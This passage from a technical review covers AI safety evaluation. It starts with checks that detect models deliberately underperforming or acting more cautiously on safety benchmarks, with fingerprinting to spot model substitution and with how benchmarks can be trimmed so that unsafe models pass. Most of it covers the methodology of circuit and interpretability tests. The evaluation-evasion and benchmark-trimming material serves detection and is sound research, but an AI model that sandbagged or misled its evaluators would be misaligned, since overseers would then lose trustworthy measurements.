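To find models that are more cautious on every item, the researchers compared each model's new ability estimate from a 40-item test with its earlier estimate. They flagged a run if the difference was larger than the smallest one that 40 items can detect at that ability level.

When the cautious prompt applied to every item, median ability rose by 1.69. On an item with a = 1 that the model used to pass half the time, it would now pass 84% of the time. Selective caution raised ability by only 0.24 to 0.35, because most responses stayed the same. The ability check flagged 84% of the runs with caution on every item, including all the runs with the plain and persona wordings that person-fit had missed. Together, the two checks detected 94–97% of the runs, whether the caution was selective or applied to every item.

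Person-fit alone flags 10% of ordinary models, so the combined false-positive rate is at least 10%. A shift in ability can also have an innocent cause. For example, retraining a model to refuse more harmful requests should raise its ability, so the evaluator needs to know whether the model has changed since the earlier test.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested only models that were following a system prompt. They did not test models trained to evade these checks, and they say such models could be harder to catch. The detection rates therefore can't support a claim that a model is not deliberately misleading its evaluators.

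### Response fingerprints

An evaluator may also want to know whether the model behind a commercial service is still the one they tested. Providers can change a model or the software that runs it without changing its name. Ability estimates are often enough to detect a substitution. Among the 134 models in the study, a 40-item test could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs on at least one benchmark.

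The remaining 41 pairs had similar abilities on every benchmark but gave different results on a median of 1,052 items. A response fingerprint uses these differences to identify a model. The evaluator saves each model's results on a fixed set of items, runs the same items later, and checks which model's saved results agree most with the new ones.

The researchers tried this with 16 services and 500 items each. The services represented 14 distinct models, and the method identified 13 of them. Two entries disagreed with each other on 8.0–9.4% of items, while each disagreed with its own earlier results on 10.0–10.2%. They were probably the same model under two names, in which case the method was right not to separate them.

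Some disagreement between runs is normal even for an unchanged model. On Do-Not-Answer, which uses a trained classifier as its judge, a typical model's results differed from its earlier ones on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, which scores answers by their similarity to reference answers, the figure was 25%, probably because a small change in wording can push a score across the threshold. Disagreement of 20% would therefore be grounds to suspect a substitution on Do-Not-Answer but not on TruthfulQA.

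One service's TruthfulQA results differed from its results two months earlier on 33.6% of items. That would be only slightly unusual for a typical model, but repeated tests of this one normally differed by just 2.0%, so something had almost certainly changed. The fingerprint can't show whether the provider replaced the model or only changed the software that runs it. Similarly, a matching fingerprint shows that the model still behaves as before on those items, not that its weights are identical.

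### Misuse of item estimates

The estimates that identify the most informative safety questions also show which questions an unsafe model is most likely to fail. Ai2 warns that someone could use the estimates to remove those questions and produce an evaluation that an unsafe model could pass. It considers the risk real but worth taking, because people can trim evaluations with existing tools and researchers benefit from knowing what each question measures.

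The estimates are easy to get because Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts the fitted BenchMIRT model under a licence that lets anyone download and modify it. Keeping such estimates private would not help much, since anyone with a public response matrix can calculate the correlation between each item and the total score.

Public estimates also make this kind of trimming easier to detect. If a developer reports results on a shortened benchmark, an outside evaluator can add up the information in its items and compare the total with that of a random subset of the same size. A subset chosen to measure models well should have more information than the random one, and a weakened subset will usually have less. The evaluator can also run the model on a random sample of the removed items. Both checks require the developer to publish the list of items, so a safety score from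 an undisclosed subset deserves little trust.

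## How mechanistic claims are tested now

To test a mechanistic claim, a researcher changes values inside the network and checks whether the output matches what the claim predicts, whereas a safety evaluator can score a model's responses without looking inside it. Interpretability researchers usually report the average result over many counterfactual pairs, which can hide large differences between pairs.

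### Testing a circuit

Suppose the claim is that a particular circuit in GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A typical test has five steps:

1. Pair the sentence with an edited version, such as one with three unrelated names.
2. Run the network on the edited version and save its internal signals.
3. Run the network on the original sentence. Let the circuit compute as usual, but replace every signal from outside it with the saved one.
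4. Compare the output with that of the intact network.
5. Repeat this for many pairs and average the results.

This test uses resampling, which takes the replacement signals from another prompt. Mean replacement uses averages over many prompts, and zero replacement uses zeros. Some researchers learn constants that keep the output as close as possible to the intact network's.

A common score compares the circuit with both the intact network and an "empty" circuit, for which the researcher replaces everything:

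faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_network − m_empty),

where m is the average logit difference. If the network has an m of 3.5, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 3.2, faithfulness is 2.7 / 3.0, or 0.9. A score above 1 means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the network does.

The choice of replacement can change which circuit looks best. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored several circuits for the indirect-object task. Two came from the automated methods ACDC, which removes connections one at a time if the output barely changes, and Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep.

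| Circuit | Mean | Resampling | Learned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 26-head circuit | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The published circuit scores closest to 1 with mean replacement and furthest from 1 with resampling. Edge Pruning's circuit scores very close to 1 with resampling but nearly 1.5 with mean replacement.

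Researchers also differ on what it means to keep a component. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, most studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections, which is an easier test than keeping only those the discovery method identified. For one small test network, Geng and colleagues' list of 30 connections grew to 587 when they added every outgoing connection of the same components.

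### Interchange interventions

A circuit test shows whether certain parts of a model are enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers find out what a part computes with an interchange intervention, which replaces one internal value with the value the model computed on another prompt.

Suppose the claim is that a particular part of a network stores whether to carry a one when the network adds two numbers. Adding 13 and 25 gives 38 without a carry, while adding 17 and 48 requires one. If the claim is right, copying the stored value from the second sum into the first should change the network's answer from 38 to 48. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs of sums for which the output after copying matches the claim's prediction.

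This accuracy depends on the mix of pairs. If neither sum requires a carry, the swap should change nothing if the claim is true. In a set where 80% of the pairs are like this, a method that failed to find the variable and swapped nothing would score 80%. *PLOT* (2026) therefore reports accuracy separately for pairs in which the variable changes and pairs in which it doesn't.

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions in a hidden state to swap. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that this learning can exaggerate the variable's effect. The paper re-examined CausalGym, a benchmark that scores methods by how far their swaps shift the odds between two answers. The median DAS score was 2.1 to 3.1 times the score for swapping the whole hidden state, which should be hard to beat because it includes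 every direction. After the researchers corrected a faulty call in the code, DAS was the only method that consistently beat the whole-state swap, and it is also the only one whose training rewards a larger effect.

Interchange intervention accuracy would not reveal this kind of exaggeration, because a pair counts as one pass however far the output moves.

### The MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, lets researchers compare methods on the same pairs. It has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find variables such as the carry.

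Both tracks use four tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, a set of school science questions. The variable track adds RAVEL, which covers facts about cities. The networks range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. MIB includes only tasks on which a network is at least 75% accurate.

Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual, so no method can benefit from easier edits. Researchers upload their circuits for scoring on a private test set. For the indirect-object task, this set has names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

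The circuit track measures faithfulness at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. If faithfulness were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD would be 0.5. CPR therefore rewards circuits that do the task well, while CMD rewards circuits that behave like the network.

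Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, published private-test results from a competition based on MIB. These are the CMD scores for Llama 3.1:

| Task | Random circuit | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Indirect objects | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| ARC, easy | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| ARC, challenge | 0.74 | 0.18 |

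By this measure, the arithmetic and indirect-object tasks are saturated. The best indirect-object scores on the other three networks were also between 0.01 and 0.03, which leaves little room to separate good methods. The leaderboard has stayed open since the competition, so the remaining tasks may now be closer to saturation.

However, a method can have a CMD close to 0 even if its small circuits, the ones people could most easily understand, are poor. The area is taken over circuit size, so circuits with less than 5% of the connections have little effect on it. A method whose circuits were useless up to 2% and perfect from 5% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.035.

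In the variable track, Arad and colleagues compared learned methods with swapping the whole hidden state. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 at the best layer:

| Variable | Whole-state swap | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: the answer | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice: its position | 68% | 94% |
| A city's continent | 62% | 89% |
| A city's country | 53% | 79% |
| Carrying the one | 45% | 65% |

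Even the crudest method scores near the maximum on the answer variable, so those pairs can't show that a more precise location is better. The carry variable is much harder. Most of the best results came from methods that add non-linear steps to DAS, and Arad and colleagues caution that such flexible methods may find variables that the network doesn't use. The multiple-choice task also has only 50 private test prompts, so a single prompt changes the score by two percentage points.

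### Edits that change the answer and edits that don't

Researchers who study other behaviours need their own pairs. The software library CircuitKIT can generate them from ordinary prompts (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*).

Three of its five main edits should change the answer. An entity swap replaces a name or place with another of the same type, a token swap replaces a word with another of the same part of speech, and a role swap reverses who did what to whom. The other two edits, a paraphrase and an irrelevant extra sentence, should not change it.

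Discovery methods are used to find the components that account for a difference in output, so they need prompt edits that change the answer. Robustness tests use edits that preserve the answer. If a circuit recovers 0.9 of the behaviour on the original prompts but only 0.6 on paraphrases, it may depend on the wording.

In generated pairs, a role swap might produce a sentence that makes no sense, and an extra sentence makes the two prompts different lengths, so they can't be compared position by position. By default, CircuitKIT drops pairs whose lengths don't match. It can also check that the label is correct and that the edit hasn't changed the meaning too much. Before discovery, it checks whether the network usually answers the original prompts correctly and whether the edit changes the output enough to measure.

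Robustness is one of six checks in the library. The others are partial replacement of the signals outside the circuit, complete replacement, stability across data samples, comparison with random circuits of the same size, and transfer to a related task. The six checks together are more informative than a single score, but each is mostly an average over whichever pairs the researcher supplied.

### Circuits that miss the network's errors

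An average over ordinary prompts mostly reflects the prompts that the network gets right. Zhang and colleagues tested the published indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small using mean replacement. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.956, and it gave the same answer as the network on 99.5% of the prompts that the network got right, but on only 15.2% of those the network got wrong.

In a separate test set, GPT-2 small was wrong on 225 of 26,000 prompts, or 0.9%. At that rate, the circuit would agree with the network on about 98.8% of all prompts. A rule of always choosing the indirect object would agree on 99.1%, without explaining anything about the network. Overall agreement therefore can't distinguish this circuit from a rule that only describes the task.

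Networks are often unsure when they make errors, so any small disturbance might flip those answers. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers on which the network was equally unsure. This narrowed the gap between how well circuits reproduced correct answers and errors on several tasks, but every indirect-object circuit they tested still reproduced correct answers better.

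They then searched for parts missing from the circuit. Adding 63 combinations of attention head and word position raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had left out computations that the network uses. In another of their experiments, shifting the output towards the repeated name recovered at least as many errors as changing the replacement signals did, so reproducing errors does not prove that an explanation is good.

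Zhang and colleagues left out two of MIB's tasks, addition and simple multiple choice, because the networks made only seven and five errors on the public test sets, too few for this kind of test. In each of the six combinations of network and task that they kept, the network made between 187 and 849 errors on the training data. On the harder ARC questions, Gemma 2 got 38% of the training prompts wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors. A shortage of errors in the data given to discovery methods therefore does not fully explain the gap.

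### Choosing the worse of two circuits

Researchers also use faithfulness scores to choose which circuit to keep. Geng and colleagues tested whether the better-scoring of two equal-sized circuits agrees more often with the intact network on new prompts.

They built a pool of circuits of widely varying quality by editing four published ones, for indirect objects, Python documentation, acronyms and Greater-Than (completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a number above 32). In each circuit, they swapped between one part and 75% of the parts for parts outside it, making 30 random versions at each swap size. This produced 630 distinct circuits, and they built a larger pool for ten small networks with known mechanisms. For indirect objects, average agreement fell from 99.0% after one swap to 47.7% after swapping 75%.

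With resampling, faithfulness scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs from the four published tasks. On Greater-Than, where the researchers measured valid completions instead of exact agreement, the rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zero replacement, which is no better than chance. These mistakes were serious, because the circuits wrongly ranked higher were worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

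A repeat of the test used circuits from four automated discovery methods. With resampling, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The two circuits in these pairs differed by only one or two percentage points on average, which makes the errors less worrying. Each circuit was tested three times on 100 prompts, so a one-point gap is three answers out of 300, and some of the apparent errors are probably noise.

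Geng and colleagues think the replacement signals partly explain the wrong rankings. A component inside the circuit still receives input from outside it, and one circuit may perform better on artificial input without being closer to the real mechanism. They tested this on 100 wrongly ranked pairs by restoring some of the original signals, which reversed the ranking in 96. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of replaced connections was enough to reverse it.

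The search tried up to 50 random restorations per pair, which makes a high success rate easier to reach, although each successful restoration also had to work on new prompts. The restored signals could carry information that the circuit would not compute itself. The experiment is good evidence that replacement signals affect the ranking, but it doesn't provide a better score. Agreement with the network is also a test of behaviour, so the "better" circuit may not be the true mechanism.

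### Errors that cancel

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by replacing a network's internal values with values from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the network should do the task as well as before. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples in which a wrong hypothesis passes.

In one example, a program should add up a list whose last number is either 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The test replaces the last number at random to check the false hypothesis that the program ignores it. In half the cases, the number stays the same and the error is still 2. In a quarter, 1 becomes −1 and the error falls to 0. In the last quarter, −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis appears perfect.

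Looking at each input separately would expose the mistake. Comparing the output with the program's original output instead of the correct sum would also expose it, since the replacement changes the output in half the cases. Cancellation is more likely when the network does the task badly, because the replacement then has more errors to remove.

### Results for single inputs

For each of three tasks, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts. They measured the KL divergence between the network's and the circuit's next-word predictions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical, and looked at the whole distribution of results.

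| Task | Average | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the network were certain of one word, a divergence of 5.15 would mean the circuit gave that word a probability of 0.6%. Yet Geng and colleagues found 99% agreement for the published indirect-object circuit. The two results probably differ because agreement compares only the possible answers, whereas KL divergence covers every word in the vocabulary. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also used replacement prompts with different places and objects, which disturb the circuit more.

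The replacement prompt can matter as much as the original. Seven of the ten worst results for Python documentation used the same replacement prompt. It had a parameter called "file", which the circuit wrongly predicted. An item in a circuit test should therefore specify both prompts.

A random sample can put a bound on most of the distribution. The largest of 59 independent results has a 95% chance of being above the 95th percentile, by the same calculation as for rare failures on safety benchmarks. The sample doesn't bound the results on the worst 5% of inputs, so researchers have to search for those inputs.

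Scores for single inputs can also be unstable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes an input on which a circuit with 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267 and a larger circuit had one of about 80, even though the researchers had fitted both circuits to that input alone. They suspect the cause is the score's denominator, which is the difference between the intact network and the empty circuit. If that difference is only 0.01, an error of 0.8 becomes a score of 80. Marking each input as a pass or failure, based on whether the circuit gives the network's answer, avoids this problem.

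Averages are noisy too. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), two estimates of the same circuit's faithfulness could differ by about 5.6 percentage points just because they came from different sets of 200 prompts. Researchers can reduce this noise by comparing circuits on the same prompts.

### Noise in SAEBench

Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard collection, and two failed basic checks.

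Targeted probe perturbation removes the features tied to one category, such as a profession, and checks whether only the classifier for that category gets worse. Spurious correlation removal deletes features tied to a misleading clue, such as gender, and checks whether a biased classifier improves. With 500 features removed, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse.

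Chanin also ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE. With 50 features removed, the average score on targeted probe perturbation was 0.094. If two SAEs were each evaluated once, their scores would need to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

The other evaluations were less noisy but were still poor at separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that were clearly not due to chance, and four of those measure only how accurately an SAE reconstructs the network's values. On nine metrics, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. A researcher who trained each variant once could easily publish a result that was due to luck.

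The most reliable evaluation of SAE features was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the original five. Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to identify a concept. With one feature per concept, the smallest reliable difference was 0.004, compared with 0.035 for the original. Chanin credits both the larger number of datasets and a better way of fitting the classifiers.

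### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Even a perfect score without noise may not identify the mechanism. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations are identifiable by listing every possible circuit in a small network. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

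They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that could implement them. They found 159 with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. At most one of these accounts can be the unique explanation, and the tests provide no basis for choosing one.

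Larger networks generally had more explanations, and training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so we don't know how common multiple explanations are in those models. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

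One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to remove a particular fault, but less reassuring for safety, because two explanations that give the same predictions on every tested prompt can still give different predictions on an untested one.

In a third paper titled *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should state which explanations their evidence can't distinguish. They compare the problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, disabling a circuit can show that it affects the output on the tested prompts, but not that it is the only place where the network computes the answer.

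More test items help only if the rival explanations predict different results on some of them. XOR has four basic inputs, which leaves few chances to find a difference. A language model accepts a huge range of prompts, and many explanations that agree on sentences about shops and drinks should disagree on other prompts. If two explanations predict the same output for every prompt and every swap, no set of counterfactual pairs will separate them.

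## Calibrating counterfactual pairs for mechanistic claims

Item response theory could help researchers find the pairs in a large pool that distinguish between rival explanations. Nobody has reported trying this, so the procedure below is a proposal that combines existing methods, and its response matrix is invented.

### How the parts correspond

| Part of the test | Testing a circuit | Testing an account of what the parts compute |
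|---|---|---|
| Respondent | A candidate circuit | A candidate account |
| Item | A counterfactual pair and a fixed way of replacing the signals outside the circuit | A counterfactual pair and a fixed internal value to swap |
| Pass | The circuit gives the intact network's answer | After the swap, the network gives the answer that the account predicts |
| Ability | Tendency to match the network | Tendency to predict the results of swaps |

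The two kinds of test need separate response matrices, because a circuit can match the network on every pair even if no one knows what its parts do.

The intervention has to be part of the item, so the same sentence with two different replacement prompts counts as two items. The benchmark paper *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. If an edit replaces John with a random name, the test measures whether the network prefers Mary to a random name, not whether it prefers Mary to John. The strength of the intervention also matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the circuit recovered from GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise in the altered input.

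A poorly chosen pair can fail to distinguish two accounts even when they differ. In a LessWrong post, the alignment researcher Evan gives the example of a network that could add three numbers, a + b + c, in several ways. Suppose a certain component stores a + b on one account and b + c on another. Both accounts give the right total for every input, so only a swap can distinguish them.

Suppose a network computes a + b + c, and we want to test whether a component stores a + b or b + c. If we run the network on 1, 2, 3 and copy in the component's value from a run on 4, 5, 6, the output should be 12 in both cases (9 + 3 or 1 + 11), so this pair can't distinguish them. Replacing 4, 5, 6 with 4, 5, 9 fixes this, because the predicted outputs are then 12 and 15.

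### The procedure

1. Write down the claim and its rivals, with the answer each predicts on each kind of pair.
2. Generate pairs that vary in more than the names.
3. Assemble candidates that range from good to badly damaged.
4. Run every candidate on every pair, and record passes and failures.
5. Fit an item response model, with priors on its parameters.
6. Read the pairs with negative discrimination before deleting any.
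7. Select pairs across the range of difficulty.
8. Compare the selection with random subsets, using candidates left out of the calibration.

### Writing down the rivals

Wang and colleagues' claim about the indirect-object task amounts to the rule "output the name that is not repeated". A simpler rule is "output the first name". On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", both rules give "Mary". On "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the non-repetition rule gives "Mary" and the first-name rule gives "John". Even a thousand pairs where the repeated name comes second, as in the first example, could not distinguish the rules, so testing the claim against the first-name rule requires sentences where it comes first.

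GPT-2 small doesn't follow the first-name rule, since it gives the right name a higher probability than the other in 99.3% of sentences from a mix of both name orders. But a researcher who used only sentences with the right name first could still find a circuit that follows the rule.

A third rule is harder to rule out: output the name that was not mentioned last. In all 15 of the sentence templates that Wang and colleagues list, in either order, the repeated name is also the last one mentioned. Varying the order therefore can't separate this rule from the claim. An unusual sentence can:

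| Sentence | Name not repeated | First name | Name not mentioned last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | John | Mary |
| John was tired. John and Mary went to the store, where a clerk gave a drink to | Mary | John | John |

A researcher would first have to check that the network gives one name a clearly higher probability than the other in the clerk sentence, where either is a reasonable ending.

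There is already some evidence against the last-mention rule. As described earlier, GPT-2 small makes many more errors when a middle sentence repeats Mary's name. When the middle sentence is about John instead, the error rate falls from 0.7% to 0.4%. John is the last name mentioned in both versions, so the rule predicts no difference between them.

### Varying the pairs

A network that gives the right answer in both name orders may reach it differently in each. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clean groups, one for each order. One name mover appears in both groups but receives very different signals. When Mary comes second, several heads mark her as the second item of a pair, and the name mover responds to that mark. When she comes first,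 the network relies on more general cues about sentence structure. In another small model, Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead.

A researcher can't know in advance which kind of variation will matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared circuits found on 136 pairs of variants of the same task. Both circuits remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in seven neither did. One circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task, but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. By contrast, circuits for completing a repeated sequence transferred both ways in all nine comparisons.

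The set also needs a variety of objects. The dataset in which uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found the failures on "kiss" and "necklace" has only eight, so other objects may cause worse failures. Combining 2 name orders, 15 wordings, 8 objects and 3 replacement prompts gives 720 items. The set should also include pairs whose edit leaves the claimed variable unchanged, so that a candidate can't pass by changing its answer every time.

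Disabling some attention heads can create further items from the same sentence. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that leaves out the backup name movers and the heads that push against the right name. On ordinary sentences, the simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the network's average logit difference, and the full circuit within 0.46. The researchers then disabled the same heads in each circuit and in the network. When they disabled random sets of heads or whole groups, the full circuit stayed close to the network, but the simpler circuit lost much more of its preference for the right name than the network did. When they searched for the most damaging sets, both circuits matched the network poorly.

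In IRT terms, the ordinary sentences look too easy to show the full circuit's advantage, and the most damaging sets look too hard. The random sets are in the useful range between them.

### Assembling the candidates

Candidate circuits are much easier to produce than language models. For the indirect-object task, Geng and colleagues made 180 of the edited copies described earlier and collected 120 distinct circuits from four discovery methods. With the published circuit, that makes 301 candidates, more than the 192 language models in the largest calibration of safety benchmarks. CircuitKIT, a library by Seth and colleagues, could supply more because it includes thirteen discovery algorithms, six of which its developers have tested on four families of models.

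These candidates vary widely in quality, which calibration requires. Circuits from the four discovery methods agreed with GPT-2 small between 85.6% and 98.1% of the time on average, compared with 99.0% for the published circuit and less than half for the most heavily edited copies. Other tasks may need different pairs. On Python documentation, the published circuit agreed with its network only 34% of the time and no discovery method averaged above 38%, so a researcher would need easier pairs there to tell a mediocre circuit from a useless one.

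Researchers can first test the calibration on a network whose mechanism is known. Mueller and colleagues trained one to perform the indirect-object task with a circuit they had specified. A researcher can run the same pairs on this network, score its true circuit alongside damaged copies, and check that the true circuit gets the highest ability estimate. The true circuit can't be added as a row in the matrix for GPT-2 small, because a circuit belongs to one network.

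The "known" mechanism also needs checking. The training method disturbs one component outside the intended circuit at a time, which penalises the network for relying on it. Evan suspects that when only one is disturbed, the others could learn to compensate for it, and so disturbs a random half of these components at each step.

### Scoring, fitting and selecting

This response matrix is invented. A 1 means the candidate gave the same answer as the network. The network answers "Mary" on the first four items and incorrectly answers "John" on the fifth, which includes the middle sentence about Mary.

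| Candidate | Mary first, drink | Mary first, necklace | John first, drink | John first, necklace | John first, Mary repeated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Lightly edited copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| First-name circuit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Heavily edited copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% |

Every candidate passes the first item, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The lightly edited copy and the first-name circuit have the same average, although the copy mostly follows the non-repetition rule and the circuit never does. Only the pair with John first and a drink separates the two cleanly.

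The last item would get a negative discrimination estimate, because only the two candidates that do worst on the other items pass it. The item is sound, although a negative estimate usually suggests a faulty one. The better circuits fail it because they give the right name where the network gives the wrong one. The same thing could easily happen with real data, since the published circuit reproduced only 15.2% of GPT-2 small's errors, while a circuit that chose between the two names at random would reproduce about half.

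Deleting such items automatically would remove the best evidence that a circuit describes the task instead of the network. It is better to calibrate the network's errors separately from its correct answers, as with harmful and harmless requests on a safety benchmark.

One ability per candidate may also be too few when a circuit combines several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found one circuit on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object was in which box. This circuit combined the parts of the circuits found on each task alone. It had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, while the single-task circuits scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's tasks. A high ability estimate therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism, and a researcher should check whether candidates do well on one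 kind of pair and badly on another.

Pass-or-fail scoring also hides some differences between the circuit and the network. On the Greater-Than task, the ten inputs on which uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found the largest divergence would all count as passes, because the circuit's top answer still matched the network's. This scoring is appropriate for claims about the network's answers, but a researcher making a claim about its confidence should keep the continuous scores and use a model designed for them.

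After fitting, the researcher can sort the pairs by difficulty and select some from each group. Calibration is worth the effort only if the selected pairs outperform random subsets of the same size on circuits not used in calibration. For a fair test, the researcher could hold out every circuit from one discovery method and compare those circuits two at a time, using 25 selected pairs to predict which circuit agrees more with the network on a separate set of pairs. The researcher would then repeat the test with 25 random pairs and compare how often each prediction is correct.

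### Separating two named hypotheses

Ranking candidates by ability is a different aim from deciding between two explanations. If a researcher wants to know whether a circuit follows the non-repetition rule or the first-name rule, the best item is the one where their predictions differ most, wherever it lies on the ability scale.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare next-word predictions, also measures this difference. *Test Assembly for Cognitive Diagnosis Using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* gives the formula for an item with two outcomes:

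D = P ln(P / Q) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P) / (1 − Q)).

P is the pass rate the true hypothesis predicts, and Q is the rate its rival predicts. The result is the average amount, in nats, by which one response favours the true hypothesis.

Suppose each rule has a 5% exception rate. With John first, the non-repetition rule predicts a pass rate of 0.95 and the first-name rule predicts 0.05, so each response gives about 2.65 nats. With Mary first, both rules predict 0.95, so the divergence is 0. For two hypotheses that predict 0.95 and 0.90, the divergence is about 0.017 nats. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes 4.6 nats, or about two independent responses at 2.65 nats each and about 275 at 0.017.

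The divergence depends heavily on the 5% allowance. With an allowance of 1%, the same pair would give 4.5 nats. With no allowance, the divergence would be infinite, and a single scoring error could refute a true claim. A researcher can estimate a reasonable allowance from pairs on which the rules agree.

Selecting pairs by information could discard the pair that separates the rules. Suppose half the candidates follow one rule and half follow the other, and both halves have the same spread of ability on the other pairs. On a pair with John first, 95% of one half and 5% of the other pass. The overall pass rate is then 50% at every level of ability, so the estimated discrimination is about 0. This can happen when such pairs are rare in the pool.

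An item with a = 2 and b = 0 is excellent for ranking candidates of average ability, but it would hardly help to choose between two good circuits at θ = 1.10 and θ = 1.47, because they would pass it 90% and 95% of the time.

Psychometricians already make this distinction in cognitive diagnostic tests, which sort students by which skills they have mastered instead of placing them on a single scale. *New Item Selection Method Accommodating Practical Constraints* explains that in adaptive versions of these tests, an item's information is its ability to distinguish between two patterns of skills. The divergence formula can also help with ranking if P and Q come from two positions on the ability scale. According to *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, Chang and Ying (1996) found that it often reduced errors in adaptive tests of fewer than 30 items, where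 early ability estimates can be far off.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) used a similar rule in *Controversial stimuli* to choose images for comparing nine neural networks as models of how people recognise handwritten digits. For each pair of networks, they generated images that one network confidently read as one digit and the other as a different digit. No answer could agree fully with both networks, so every answer counted against at least one. The researchers showed 30 people 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. One network predicted people's answers best, but none explained them fully. Choosing items on which two hypotheses disagree can show which is better, but both may be wrong.

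The method has also worked for judgments of faces. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six networks using random faces, systematically varied faces and faces chosen to make the networks disagree. On the last set, one network matched people's judgments significantly better than the other five. In a circuit test, the whole network would replace the people, and the candidate circuits would replace the competing networks.

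With more than two hypotheses, a researcher can look for the item on which their predictions differ most overall. *ATLAS* (2026), an automated-science system unrelated to the adaptive test of the same name, uses this method to choose experiments for comparing mechanistic models. The choice of item still depends on the researcher's aim. The clerk sentence separates the non-repetition rule from both of its rivals, while an ordinary sentence with John first cannot separate it from the last-mention rule.

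Wang and colleagues tested two competing hypotheses about how some heads steer attention away from the repeated name. The heads could pass on either the name's position or the name itself. The researchers replaced the output of these heads with their output on sentences in which the position, the name or both had changed. If the heads passed on only position, reversing it should reverse the network's preference, and changing the name should have no effect.

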